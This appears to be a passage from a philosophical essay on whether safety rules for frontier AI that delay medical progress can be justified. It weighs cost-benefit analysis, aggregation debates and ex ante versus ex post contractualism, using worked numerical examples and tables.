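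A prioritarian could defend giving deaths among the ill some extra weight, but five times is a lot. An analyst who counted years of life might give them less weight than other deaths. If a treatment would give each ill person 5 more years, and the people the rule saves from an accident have an average of 40 years left, a death among the ill would count one-eighth as much as a death in the accident. The possibility of 1,400-year lives would not necessarily raise k. Most of the people saved from an accident would still be alive when the treatments arrived, so they would have just as many years to lose.

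The number of deaths is a more serious worry. Even if these deaths get no extra weight, the total turns negative if delay causes more than 1,000 of them a year. If 1 million people, or 1 percent of the country's population, die each year, 1,000 more deaths would be an increase of only 0.1 percent. A rule that seriously slowed medical progress could easily cause that many. The calculation is the same whether a delayed cure counts as a harm or as a withheld benefit, though the distinction matters more for compensation.

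### Which rules would delay medicine

Many mandatory safety measures would hardly delay treatments. A developer can publish a safety framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers without holding back a model, and an annual audit can take place while development continues. These duties take staff time and money, but patients would lose much less from them than from the illustrative rule, which delays releases.

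Compulsory testing delays a release only if it takes longer than the developer's own preparations. The effect on patients then depends on what else is holding up treatments. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. But a delay can still harm patients. If a model discovers a drug three months later than it otherwise would, and the trials take eight years either way, patients get the drug three months late unless it would have had to wait anyway, for example for a place in a trial.

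A three-month wait before each release might keep medicine about three months behind, as long as developers keep working on the next model during the wait. A cap on computing power or a ban on training new models could do more damage, because the delay could grow every year. Some policies with other aims would have a similar effect, such as the limits on chip exports and taxes on data centres that Bostrom mentions.

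A rule that delays public release could still let medical researchers use a model under supervision. Bostrom notes that specialised uses of AGI might produce medical breakthroughs without full deployment. Such an exception would work best when the main danger is misuse by the public, and would help less if the model might escape its developer's control. The researchers' access would need strict security if a model that can design medicines can also help design biological weapons.

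## Whether many small losses can outweigh a few deaths

In the illustrative sum, the customers' losses of $100 each together count as much as 400 deaths, and the owners' losses of $600 each count in total as much as another 600. The rule passes because it prevents 2,000 deaths. If it prevented only 1,100, it would fail, even though it causes only 200 deaths, all among the seriously ill.

Philosophers use the term "aggregation" for adding up different people's gains and losses so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. Some philosophers think aggregation is a mistake whatever value of a statistical life (VSL) or distributional weight the analyst uses.

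### The separateness of persons

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), both objected that adding up well-being ignores the separateness of persons. One person's loss, they argued, is not made good by another person's gain. The legal scholar Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, directs the same objection at cost-benefit analysis. It has four steps:

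1. A person may reasonably accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, because the same person receives both. A car buyer who pays extra for better brakes has less money but is safer.
2. Cost-benefit analysis applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if one person received all the gains and losses.
3. Nobody receives them all. When they fall on different people, the losers have only their losses.
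4. The reason that justified the car buyer's choice is therefore missing, and a larger total does not by itself justify the loss to the people who bear it.

The separateness of persons means that a trade-off between people needs some further justification, not that every such trade-off is wrong. A $100 tax that pays for a child's emergency surgery leaves the taxpayer worse off, but few people would say that it forbids the tax. Rawls and Nozick went on to different conclusions. Rawls looked for principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society, while Nozick argued that individuals have rights that no larger social gain can override.

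Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can answer that it respects people by counting everyone's interests equally. *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs* (Simons, 2008) quotes the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who doubts that treating interests equally amounts to treating persons equally. When someone imposes a risk because its benefits exceed its costs, that person keeps the benefits and someone else bears the costs.

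The objection is much weaker if the losers actually receive compensation. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a shipowner kept a ship tied to a dock during a storm. The ship survived but damaged the dock, and the court made the shipowner pay for the damage. Keating accepts cost-benefit reasoning here because docks and ships are replaceable and the payment could make up for the loss, but no payment can compensate someone who has died.

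### The technician in the transmitter

A well-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Keating's version, transmitting equipment has fallen on a television technician during a live sports broadcast. He is in agony and may die, and the only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for 30 minutes.

If a billion people are watching and each would pay two cents to avoid the interruption, their losses come to $20 million. That is twice the usual VSL, so an analyst who used that figure would leave the technician where he is. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, and adding another billion viewers doesn't seem to make it any better.

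A defender could reply that the analyst has misused the VSL, which applies only to small risks. If the technician would not let the broadcast continue for any sum, the viewers could not compensate him, and continuing would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test.

This reply is less useful in Scanlon's original case, where the technician is in severe pain but his injury will not get worse. He might accept $5 million to endure the rest of the match, and the viewers could easily afford it. But it would still be wrong to leave him there without asking or paying him. The viewers' small losses do not seem to add up to enough to justify this, even when compensation is possible in principle.

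### Whether the number of people matters

If small losses to many viewers don't add up, perhaps losses to different people never do. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, came close to this position. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, describes Taurek's main example, in which a rescuer has a limited supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each.

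Most people would save five people rather than one if they could not save all six. Taurek thought the rescuer had no duty to do so, and he favoured tossing a coin. Sanders explains the coin toss as a way of showing equal concern for everyone, since each of the six then has a 50 percent chance of being saved. On this view, the rescuer should toss the coin even if the choice is between one person and ten billion.

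Taurek's reason is that a person's loss doesn't grow when other people suffer the same loss. Each of the five would lose one life, just as David would. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) concedes that this may be true but asks why the additional losses should count for nothing. It could be worse for five people to die than for one, even if no one suffers a greater loss.

Another of Taurek's arguments concerns a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. In Parfit's restatement (*Innumerate Ethics*, 1978), the first premise is that the person whose arm is at risk could permissibly save the arm if the choice were theirs. The second is that a bystander ought to do whatever that person ought to do. It would follow that a bystander is not required to save the life. Parfit questions the second premise, and the two choosers clearly differ, because the arm does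 not belong to the bystander. A government choosing a safety rule is in the bystander's position.

*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that anyone who ignores the numbers will make inconsistent choices. Taurek treated public rescue services as a special case. Citizens who jointly paid for one might all agree in advance that it should save the larger group, since that policy would give each of them a better chance of being saved.

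Scanlon tried to justify saving the five without adding up their claims. David's claim balances the equal claim of one of the five, and the other four break the tie. Simons notes that critics still consider this aggregation, and it works only when the individual losses are equal. Suppose a rescuer can either save five people from each losing a limb or save a sixth from losing a limb and having a mild headache. The sixth person has the strongest single claim, so there is no tie to break, and a rescuer who compared people only one at a time would save the sixth instead of the five.

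### Lives and convenience

The philosopher Alastair Norcross takes the opposite view from Taurek. As Simons explains, Norcross points out that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would prevent many deaths, and its main drawback would be longer journeys. Yet few people think governments must impose such a limit. If we accept road deaths for the sake of convenience, Norcross argues, we can't also claim that no number of small benefits could outweigh a life.

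Norcross (1997) also gives an argument in *Comparing Harms* that does not depend on roads. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations, which are less bad than an even larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. In a shorter version, one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, so one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

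Someone can reject this conclusion in two ways, but Norcross thinks both have serious drawbacks. One is to deny a step in the chain, for example by claiming that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. The other is to deny that "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next. The headaches would then be worse than the broken legs, the broken legs worse than the death, and the death worse than the headaches. The driver of a runaway trolley who had to choose among them would have no acceptable option, because each would be worse than one of the others.

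The speed-limit example is less decisive than the chain, because a person could accept a higher speed limit and still want to stop the broadcast. Most people who die on a highway were using it themselves and had gained from the higher limit, and nobody knew in advance who would die. The technician, by contrast, gains nothing from the broadcast, and everybody knows who he is.

But the example shows how much a complete ban on aggregation would rule out. According to Simons, Scanlon conceded that his approach seemed to condemn fast driving and large construction projects when their only justification was small benefits to many people. Scanlon called his treatment of aggregation the least satisfactory part of the book.

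### Adding only claims of similar size

Many philosophers want a position between Taurek's and Norcross's. They would save a large number of people from paralysis before saving one person from death, but would not let anyone die to prevent headaches, however many there were. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) calls this position limited aggregation, which allows claims to be added together only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. Hart applies the idea to a World Cup version of the transmitter case. A claim to be saved from paraplegia is strong enough to count against a death, but a claim to watch the match without interruption is not.

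An influential version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. It has five parts, which Tomlin sets out:

1. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger if help would do the person more good, and if the person would be worse off without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
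5. The right option satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Without the fourth part, this would be much like the prioritarian formula. The fourth part could also stop Norcross's chain, because a headache is never relevant to a death, even if each injury in between is relevant to the next more serious one. Tomlin thinks this is defensible for a rule about whom to save, because such a rule, unlike a ranking of outcomes, can favor A over B and B over C without favoring A over C.

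The main technical difficulty is that claims that should make no difference can change the verdict. Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 95, from severe impairment 10, and from mild impairment 1.5. Claims to be saved from mild impairment are relevant to claims to be saved from severe impairment, but not to claims to be saved from death.

A rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people from severe impairment. The ten people's claims total 100 and the dying person's claim is 95, so the rescuer should save the ten. Now add ten people facing mild impairment to each side. The claims added to the dying person's side count because they compete with claims to be saved from severe impairment, and they raise that side's total to 110. The claims added to the other side don't count because they compete with a claim to be saved from death, so that side's total stays at 100.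 The rescuer should now save the dying person's side, even though the same claims were added to both sides.

Tomlin considers another reading, which compares every claim with the strongest one on either side. That avoids the reversal but leads to a stranger one, in which a group loses its rescue because someone in greater need joins it. Suppose a hundred people facing mild impairment, whose claims total 150, outweigh ten people facing severe impairment. If a dying person joins the hundred, the hundred's claims become irrelevant. Their side's total falls to 95, the strength of the dying person's claim alone, and the rescuer should now save the ten.

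Merging two decisions can also change the result, and with these numbers it does so on both readings.

| Decision | Option A | Option B | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 severe impairments avoided: 100 | 1 death avoided: 95 | A |
| Second | 10 mild impairments avoided: 15 | 1 severe impairment avoided: 10 | A |
| Both together | 10 severe and 10 mild impairments avoided: 100 | 1 death and 1 severe impairment avoided: 105 | B |

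In the merged decision, the mild impairments no longer count, because a death is at stake on the other side. A legislature could therefore change which option was right by combining two safety measures in one bill. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's criticisms. But supporters still have to decide which claims belong to the same choice and how close in size two claims must be for the smaller one to count.

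### Keating on the priority of avoiding harm

Keating draws a similar limit from the law. He argues that avoiding serious harm should take priority over providing benefits. He defines harm narrowly as a condition that impairs a person's normal powers, such as blindness, a broken limb or chronic pain. Losing money usually isn't harm in this sense. A business owner may bankrupt a competitor by selling a better product but may not break the competitor's finger, even though most people would rather have a broken finger than lose their business.

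The priority rests on what people need to run their own lives. A serious injury interferes with almost any plan, while the value of most benefits depends on the particular plan a person has. Keating concludes that only something of comparable importance can justify a significant risk of serious harm. The enjoyment of millions of viewers is not comparable to the technician's life. Keating uses this argument to defend American laws that demand more safety than a cost-benefit analysis would.

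Defenders of cost-benefit analysis find such laws irrational. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, quotes several of them, including the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who describes choosing the policy with the largest net benefit as a principle "to which seemingly no sensible person could object". On this view, spending $20 million to avoid $10 million worth of harm leaves society with less of what it values. Keating agrees that this follows if every gain and loss can be exchanged at some price, but he rejects that assumption.

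A more practical reply is that the money might save more lives elsewhere. The illustrative rule prevents a net 1,800 deaths for $10 billion. If that money would otherwise pay for vaccines or safer roads that prevented 3,000 deaths, adopting the rule would result in 1,200 more deaths. Anyone who gives priority to avoiding harm has to take this seriously. But the reply holds only if the money would otherwise go to such measures, and customers who kept their $100 would probably spend most of it on other things.

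Defenders also point out that everyone accepts some trade-offs. Keating (2019) discusses Robert MacCoun's report that many of MacCoun's students recoil from putting a money value on life, yet most admit that policy analysts have to do it. Keating rejects the idea that safety must either have absolute priority or be exchangeable for every other good. He had already accepted that we must trade lives against goods as ordinary as convenience in *Pricelessness and Life* (2005). He argues that a world without risk would have no farming, building or travel, so we must accept some background risk to be able to act at all. This is a sensible limit, but it makes his position less definite, because someone still has to judge which goods are important enough to justify risk.

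This priority doesn't clearly favour either side when a safety rule delays a cure. On Keating's definition, a serious illness is a harm whether or not anyone caused it, so the patients waiting for the cure also have an interest in avoiding harm. The law usually imposes stronger duties not to injure people than to help them, but whether a delayed treatment counts as an injury or as help withheld depends on the baseline it is compared with.

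### If everyone knew who would die

Suppose the deaths in the illustrative example were certain and everyone knew the victims' names. If the rule is adopted, 200 patients will die because their treatments come too late, but 2,000 other people who would have died in accidents will live.

Each customer would lose $100, about 0.1 percent of an $80,000 income, and each owner would lose 0.3 percent of a $200,000 income. Under limited aggregation, neither loss is close enough in size to a death to count. Tomlin's two readings give the same result here because lives are at stake on both sides. The $10 billion in money costs therefore doesn't count against the rule. The rule had to prevent 1,200 deaths to break even in the cost-benefit analysis, but under limited aggregation it only has to prevent more than 200.

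This may go too far. A rule that prevented 201 deaths would pass, although it would cost $10 billion and save only one more person than it killed. Such rules could also accumulate. A hundred would cost each customer $10,000, an eighth of their income. The separateness of persons is no objection to adding up one person's losses, and at some point the total might be large enough to count against a death. A government therefore couldn't keep ignoring the $100 by looking at each rule separately.

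How the cost is spread also matters. If the same $10 billion fell on 100,000 people, at $100,000 each, some might lose their homes or businesses, and their claims could be relevant. The same limit applies to a rule's benefits. Sparing millions of people a minor annoyance from AI products could not justify a rule that caused 200 deaths by delaying treatment.

Without the money costs, the original example is a conflict between 200 lives and 2,000. Taurek would see no duty to save the larger group. Scanlon's tie-breaker would match each of the 200 patients with one of the 2,000 and favour the larger group because 1,800 people's claims are left unmatched. Limited aggregation also favours the 2,000, unless each patient's claim is more than ten times as strong as the claim of each person in the larger group. With the money costs included, the total turned against the rule when each patient's claim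 was only five times as strong.

A real government would know only that the rule slightly lowers most people's chance of dying and raises it for the seriously ill, not which individuals would live or die because of it. Some philosophers think this uncertainty changes what each person can reasonably object to.

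## Justifying a risk to each person who bears it

Scanlon's own theory of right and wrong is a form of contractualism, the view that an act is permissible only if a principle allowing it can be justified to each person affected. For Scanlon, this means that nobody could reasonably reject the principle. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two limits on reasonable rejection. First, people may appeal only to their own reasons, such as what they stand to lose, so a million people cannot combine their small complaints into one large one. Second, nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In most cases, whether a principle can be reasonably rejected therefore depends on the strongest individual complaint.

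This is straightforward when everyone knows what will happen. The technician in the transmitter has a far stronger complaint than any viewer, so the broadcast must stop. But a person who drives to work doesn't know whether the trip will kill someone. If any chance of a death counted as a death, it would outweigh the convenience of driving, and driving would be wrong. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles seem to be aggregation under another name, and that the others "would rule out all action" if we extended them to ordinary conduct that puts other people at some risk.

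Contractualists therefore need a theory of risk, and they have developed two main ones. Ex ante contractualism bases complaints on people's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualism bases them on what happens to people in the end.

Air travel shows how the ex ante and ex post views differ. Parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people on the ground, some of whom never fly. In a version that Endörfer discusses, 10 million such people live under flight paths, and each has a lifetime risk of one in a million of being hit. On the ex ante view, flying is permissible because each of them can complain only about that tiny risk, which is a weaker complaint than a traveller's about losing air travel altogether. But an average of ten would be hit, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody will be is less than 1 in 20,000. On the ex post view, flying is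 wrong because somebody will almost certainly be severely injured, and no traveller would lose that much from a ban.

### Complaints about prospects

Aaron James and Johann Frick are two of the main defenders of the ex ante view. James worries that, on the ex post view, "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer). Frick's main argument starts from a choice that affects only one person. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out this argument and then criticises it.

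A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a separate 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whose names we know die |

Suppose that full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it over vaccine 1. The same is true of every other child. If we choose vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, but we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child given what we knew, which we couldn't say if we chose vaccine 1.

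On the ex post view, choosing vaccine 2 is wrong because some child will almost certainly die, and dying is worse than living with a paralysed leg. Choosing vaccine 3 is wrong for the same reason. Frick thinks this view overlooks an important difference, since only vaccine 3 gives the 1,000 doomed children no chance of survival. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but has since changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

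The principle behind the vaccine argument resembles the Pareto test for a policy, but applies to prospects. If one option gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative, we should choose it. The illustrative rule does not qualify, because it makes the seriously ill less safe.

When people's prospects conflict, Frick compares their complaints one at a time. In another of his cases, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer, lowering the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. That would save two lives on average. Frick would still rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and each of the other miners would gain only a 2-percentage-point reduction in risk.

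If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but Jones would still have the strongest complaint. Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" here and would let other moral principles that consider the total loss of life override it. Rüger replies that a theory loses much of its value if its supporters can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. A supporter of the ex post view could also use those principles to justify vaccine 2.

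Public health officials often face conflicts like this one. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a tension between saving the greater number of people and saving those most at risk, which he traces to Geoffrey Rose's work on prevention. He argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many of these cases but perhaps cannot fit all of them. The illustrative rule creates the same tension because it saves the greater number, but the seriously ill face the greatest risk from it.

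### When nobody knows who the victims are

The most serious objection to the ex ante view is that it can allow certain harm to a few people as long as nobody knows who they are. Rüger changes the third vaccine to show this. Doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine will not work, but a computer failure has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so the ex ante complaints are the same as for vaccine 2, and the vaccine becomes permissible. It seems odd that losing a list could make this difference when the same 1,000 children will die.

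In Rüger's other main example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, leaving each occupant slightly but permanently disfigured. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5, and death lowers it to 0.

If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist will spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, while shooting at the other 25 gives each of them 9.52. An ex ante contractualist would therefore let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box.

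This result depends on the number of hostages. With 20 people in heavy boxes the options are equally good, and with fewer, sparing the person in the ordinary box would be better. Adding a hostage doesn't make anyone's death or disfigurement worse, so Rüger thinks the ex ante view brings back the aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid.

A defender can reply that all 26 hostages would choose this option if they thought only of their own interests. The reply is good, but it doesn't remove the problem with the lost list, because a decision-maker can weaken people's complaints by knowing less about them. Suppose a medical registry could show which 200 patients will die because of the illustrative rule. If the government reads it, those patients can complain of certain death. If it doesn't, each of the 1 million ill people can complain only of an added risk of 20 in 100,000. Frick allows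 a policy to go ahead when identifying the victims would be too expensive, but that exception doesn't cover a government that could identify them cheaply but prefers not to.

### Complaints about outcomes

The ex post view avoids this problem because it counts a death the same whether or not anyone can name the victim in advance. But it has difficulty with air travel, which puts some people at risk without benefiting them. Elizabeth Ashford argues that avoiding everything of this kind would be extremely burdensome.

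Endörfer answers that the ex post view needs to forbid only foreseeable harm, not every remote risk. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1 in n chance of suffering it, which he says makes it almost certain that at least one person will. But these are two different thresholds, because if the risks are independent and n is large, the chance that at least one person suffers the harm is only about 63 percent. Air travel exceeds both thresholds, so it would still be wrong on this view unless the theory allows for something else, such as compensation for the injured, which Endörfer favours.

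When a harm is uncertain, supporters of the ex post view can discount a complaint about it by the chance that the harm will not occur. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) gives an example in which Bernard has a fatal disease and needs five doses of a medicine. The same doses could vaccinate five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease and die.

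Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest complaint, because he faces almost certain death and each of the other five has a 1 in 5 risk. Ex post, one person will die whichever option we choose, so the complaints on each side are equally strong. If there is only a 60 percent chance that one of the five will catch the disease, the complaint of whoever would die counts 60 percent as much as it would if the death were certain.

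The calculation is different if each of the five has an independent 1 in 5 risk. Anywhere from zero to five people could then die, and Curran discounts each possible death by its own probability. The first counts for about 67 percent of a death, the second for 26 percent, the third for 6 percent and the last two for less than 1 percent each. These add up to one expected death, but if we can't add complaints together, we can only compare the strongest one with Bernard's, and it is about 67 percent as strong.

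Curran discounts complaints because otherwise the ex post view would forbid almost everything. If a new flight path created a tiny chance of a plane crashing on an inhabited island, an islander's undiscounted complaint of death would outweigh any traveller's claim.

### One shared catastrophe instead of separate deaths

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) uses this method to show that views which limit aggregation give little weight to small chances of catastrophe. In the main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or donate to AI safety research. A country of 100 million people has a one in a million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that chance. The research would save 50 lives on average, compared with about ten for the treatment.

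Ex ante, each patient faces almost certain death, while the research would lower each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time will fund the treatment. Curran argues that a supporter of limited aggregation should do the same, because complaints this small are not relevant when weighed against a nearly certain death.

Her argument uses what she calls the sacrifice test. A smaller complaint is relevant to a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would save someone else from the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. Crossing gives him a very small chance of dying, but it would be wrong for him not to help, so his complaint against that risk is not relevant to the child's.

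Curran accepts that the ex post view would favour the research if each citizen had an independent risk. About 100 citizens would then die if Arthur chose the treatment and about 50 if he chose the research, so he could tell the ten patients that the research would save a larger number of others.

But the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur has to consider 100 million complaints of death, each discounted to one two-millionth of its full strength, while the ten patients' complaints are hardly discounted. If he could add up the 100 million complaints, they would equal 50 deaths. Curran thinks he can't, because nobody could refuse to save a life just to avoid a 1 in 2 million chance of dying. Arthur also can't tell the patients that others will live because of his choice, since he is almost certain that the research will save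 nobody.

One objection is that the example starts with an unusually small risk, while many people think the risk from AI is much larger. Curran replies that the size of the reduction matters, not the original risk. If Arthur's donation could lower a 10 percent risk by only 1 in 2 million, the complaints would be just as weak.

Another reply is to decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. All the complaints in Arthur's case are about death, so they would all be relevant and could then be discounted and added up. Curran answers that this would bring back the problem with air travel, because the islander's complaint of death, however unlikely, would again make every traveller's claim irrelevant.

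Some people will conclude that we should aggregate after all. Curran takes this possibility seriously, and acknowledges that the argument also seems to count against many measures to prevent natural disasters. She thinks there might be no moral theory that consistently lets us protect people from catastrophes and also forbids letting one person die to spare many others an inconvenience.

Her result can be hard to accept. Suppose a government can either save one patient or repair a dam that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing and killing 50,000 people. The repair would save 50 lives on average, but if the government compares discounted complaints one at a time, it must save the patient and leave the dam unrepaired. A supporter of limited aggregation could avoid this by arguing that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is large enough to count, but would then have to explain how large a risk must be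 to count.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a conclusion similar to Curran's, that contractualism favors charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets, over projects that slightly reduce the risk of human extinction. It assumes the ex ante view, partly because that view can justify mass vaccination. Donors can be highly confident of greatly helping poor people alive today, while each person protected by an extinction-prevention project gains very little. Future people have even weaker claims, because each has only a tiny chance of existing.

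This argument depends on how much a net reduces one child's risk of dying, since most children who sleep under nets would have survived anyway. But even a reduction of 1 in 500 would make the child's claim 100 times as strong as a healthy person's claim to the illustrative safety rule.

Both arguments concern donors deciding whom to help, whereas a safety rule stops a developer from putting people at risk. Some contractualists would give more weight to a complaint about being put at risk than to one about not being helped, but the sizes of the risks matter in either case.

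### Applying both views to the illustrative rule

In the illustrative example, having no rule adds 2 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of death of each person who is not ill. The rule adds a net 18 in 100,000 to the risk of each ill person. The strongest ex ante complaint against the rule is therefore nine times as strong as the strongest complaint against having no rule. A contractualist who compares these complaints one at a time must reject the rule.

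The rule would pass this comparison if the delay in treatments caused fewer than 40 deaths a year instead of 200. The net increase in risk to people who are ill would then be less than 2 in 100,000. In the cost-benefit analysis, the rule could cause up to 1,000 deaths and still pass. An exemption that let medical researchers keep using frontier models would therefore matter much more to an ex ante contractualist than to a cost-benefit analyst.

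Discounting also makes the money costs relevant again. A $100 loss seems irrelevant next to a certain death, but it isn't trivial next to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death, which the example values at $200. The owners' net loss of $400 may look larger than the safety benefit to a person earning $40,000, but if a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, $400 matters to an owner only about as much as $80 would to that person. The ill therefore still have the strongest complaint against the rule.

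An ex ante contractualist who accepts limited aggregation could reach the opposite result. A complaint about a risk of 2 in 100,000 seems strong enough to count against one about a risk of 18 in 100,000. In Tomlin's example, a claim of strength 10 counts against one of strength 95, which is a slightly larger ratio. The complaints also seem to pass the sacrifice test, since a person could probably refuse the smaller risk even if accepting it would spare a stranger the larger one. Together, the complaints of the 99 million people who are not ill are equivalent to 1,980 deaths and those of the ill to 180, so the rule passes. Curran's ex ante argument doesn't rule this out, because each patient in her example has about 2 million times as much at stake as each citizen.

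It also matters when the rule is adopted. Suppose the government adopts it decades in advance, when everyone is equally likely to be among the ill once it takes effect. The delay in treatments then adds only 0.2 in 100,000 to each person's expected risk, and the rule removes 2 in 100,000. Leaving money aside, everyone has better prospects with the rule, although the rule will still cause the same number of deaths.

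The ex post result depends on how the 2,000 deaths would happen. If they are separate accidents with independent risks, the rule will almost certainly save between 1,800 and 2,200 people a year. About 200 ill people will die because of the rule. Since people will die with or without the rule, both a contractualist who lets numbers break ties and a supporter of limited aggregation will favour it.

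Suppose instead that the rule removes a 1 in 50,000 chance each year that everyone in the country will die. It still prevents 2,000 deaths on average, and each person's risk still falls by 2 in 100,000. But each of the 100 million people now has a complaint that counts for only one fifty-thousandth of a death, while the delay in treatments will still almost certainly kill about 200 people. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must therefore reject the rule. Limited aggregation probably gives the same result, because it would be wrong to let a stranger die just to avoid a 1 in 50,000 risk of dying.

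| Method | 2,000 separate deaths a year | 1 in 50,000 chance a year that everyone dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Passes, +$8 billion | Passes, +$8 billion |
| Ex ante, one complaint at a time | Fails | Fails |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time, numbers break ties | Passes | Fails |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | Passes | Probably fails |

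Refusing to aggregate can therefore count for or against a safety rule. It supports the illustrative rule if many people would almost certainly die without it and the rule imposes only small financial losses. But it counts against the rule when the rule offers a small chance of avoiding a catastrophe and exposes a few people to a much larger risk.

### If a catastrophe is much more likely

The illustrative rule is easier to justify if it reduces risk by more. Suppose the delay in treatments still adds 20 in 100,000 to each ill person's risk. If the rule cuts everyone's yearly risk by more than 10 in 100,000, an ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one at a time will accept it. The rule would then prevent more than 10,000 deaths a year on average, which is more than 50 for each death it causes. If the cut exceeds 20 in 100,000, even the ill are safer with the rule, and only the people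 who pay for it could still object.

Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate for their package of measures was equivalent to cutting each American's annual risk by about 5.5 in 100,000. The estimate they considered more reasonable, a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe, was equivalent to about 28 in 100,000. Leaving aside any complaints about money, a safety rule with the same costs as the illustrative one would fail the one-at-a-time comparison at the first figure and pass at the second.

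On the ex post view, a shared catastrophe would have to be much more likely before it could justify the rule. Even if the rule cut the chance of everyone dying by 1 percentage point a year, each person's complaint would count for only a hundredth of a death. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would still favour the 200 patients, although the rule would save a million people on average.

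With limited aggregation, the rule passes once the complaints are strong enough to be relevant. The sacrifice test suggests that this threshold lies between a 1 in 50,000 risk, which a person should accept to save a stranger's life, and perhaps a 10 percent risk, which most people think they may refuse. But the result changes abruptly at the threshold. If it were 1 percent, a cut in risk just above it would count as preventing a million deaths, while a cut just below it would not count at all. An analyst without a precise estimate of the risk might be unable to tell which side of the threshold the rule was on.

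The result can also depend on whether the government assesses its safety rules separately or together. Suppose 500 rules each remove a different 1 in 50,000 chance of a catastrophe and each cause 200 deaths. Together they would lower every person's risk by about 1 percentage point and cause 100,000 deaths. Adding up the 500 small reductions does not ignore the separateness of persons, because each person receives all of them. Limited aggregation would reject each rule considered alone. But if a 1 percent risk is large enough to be relevant, it favours the whole programme, because the programme saves about a million people on average.

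## Consent, compensation and who is imposing on whom

Comparing complaints treats having the rule and not having it as equivalent kinds of option. Many people would object that one option wrongs somebody, while the other only withholds a benefit. They disagree about which option does the wrong because they start from different baselines. A baseline is the situation used to judge whether an option harms somebody or only withholds a benefit.

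Who is imposing on whom depends on what people are entitled to. If people are entitled not to be put in danger without their agreement, a developer that releases an untested model is imposing on everyone in the illustrative country, and the rule merely stops it. If developers and customers are instead entitled to build and buy whatever they like until it injures someone, the state is imposing on them, and everyone else is getting extra safety at their expense.

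The baseline affects who owes money to whom. If people are entitled to safety, nobody owes the owners anything for the $4 billion they lose under the illustrative rule, and without the rule the 89 million people it would have benefited could demand $13.8 billion. If developers are entitled to release their models, those 89 million people can demand nothing, and whoever wants the rule should compensate the losers for their $5.8 billion in losses.

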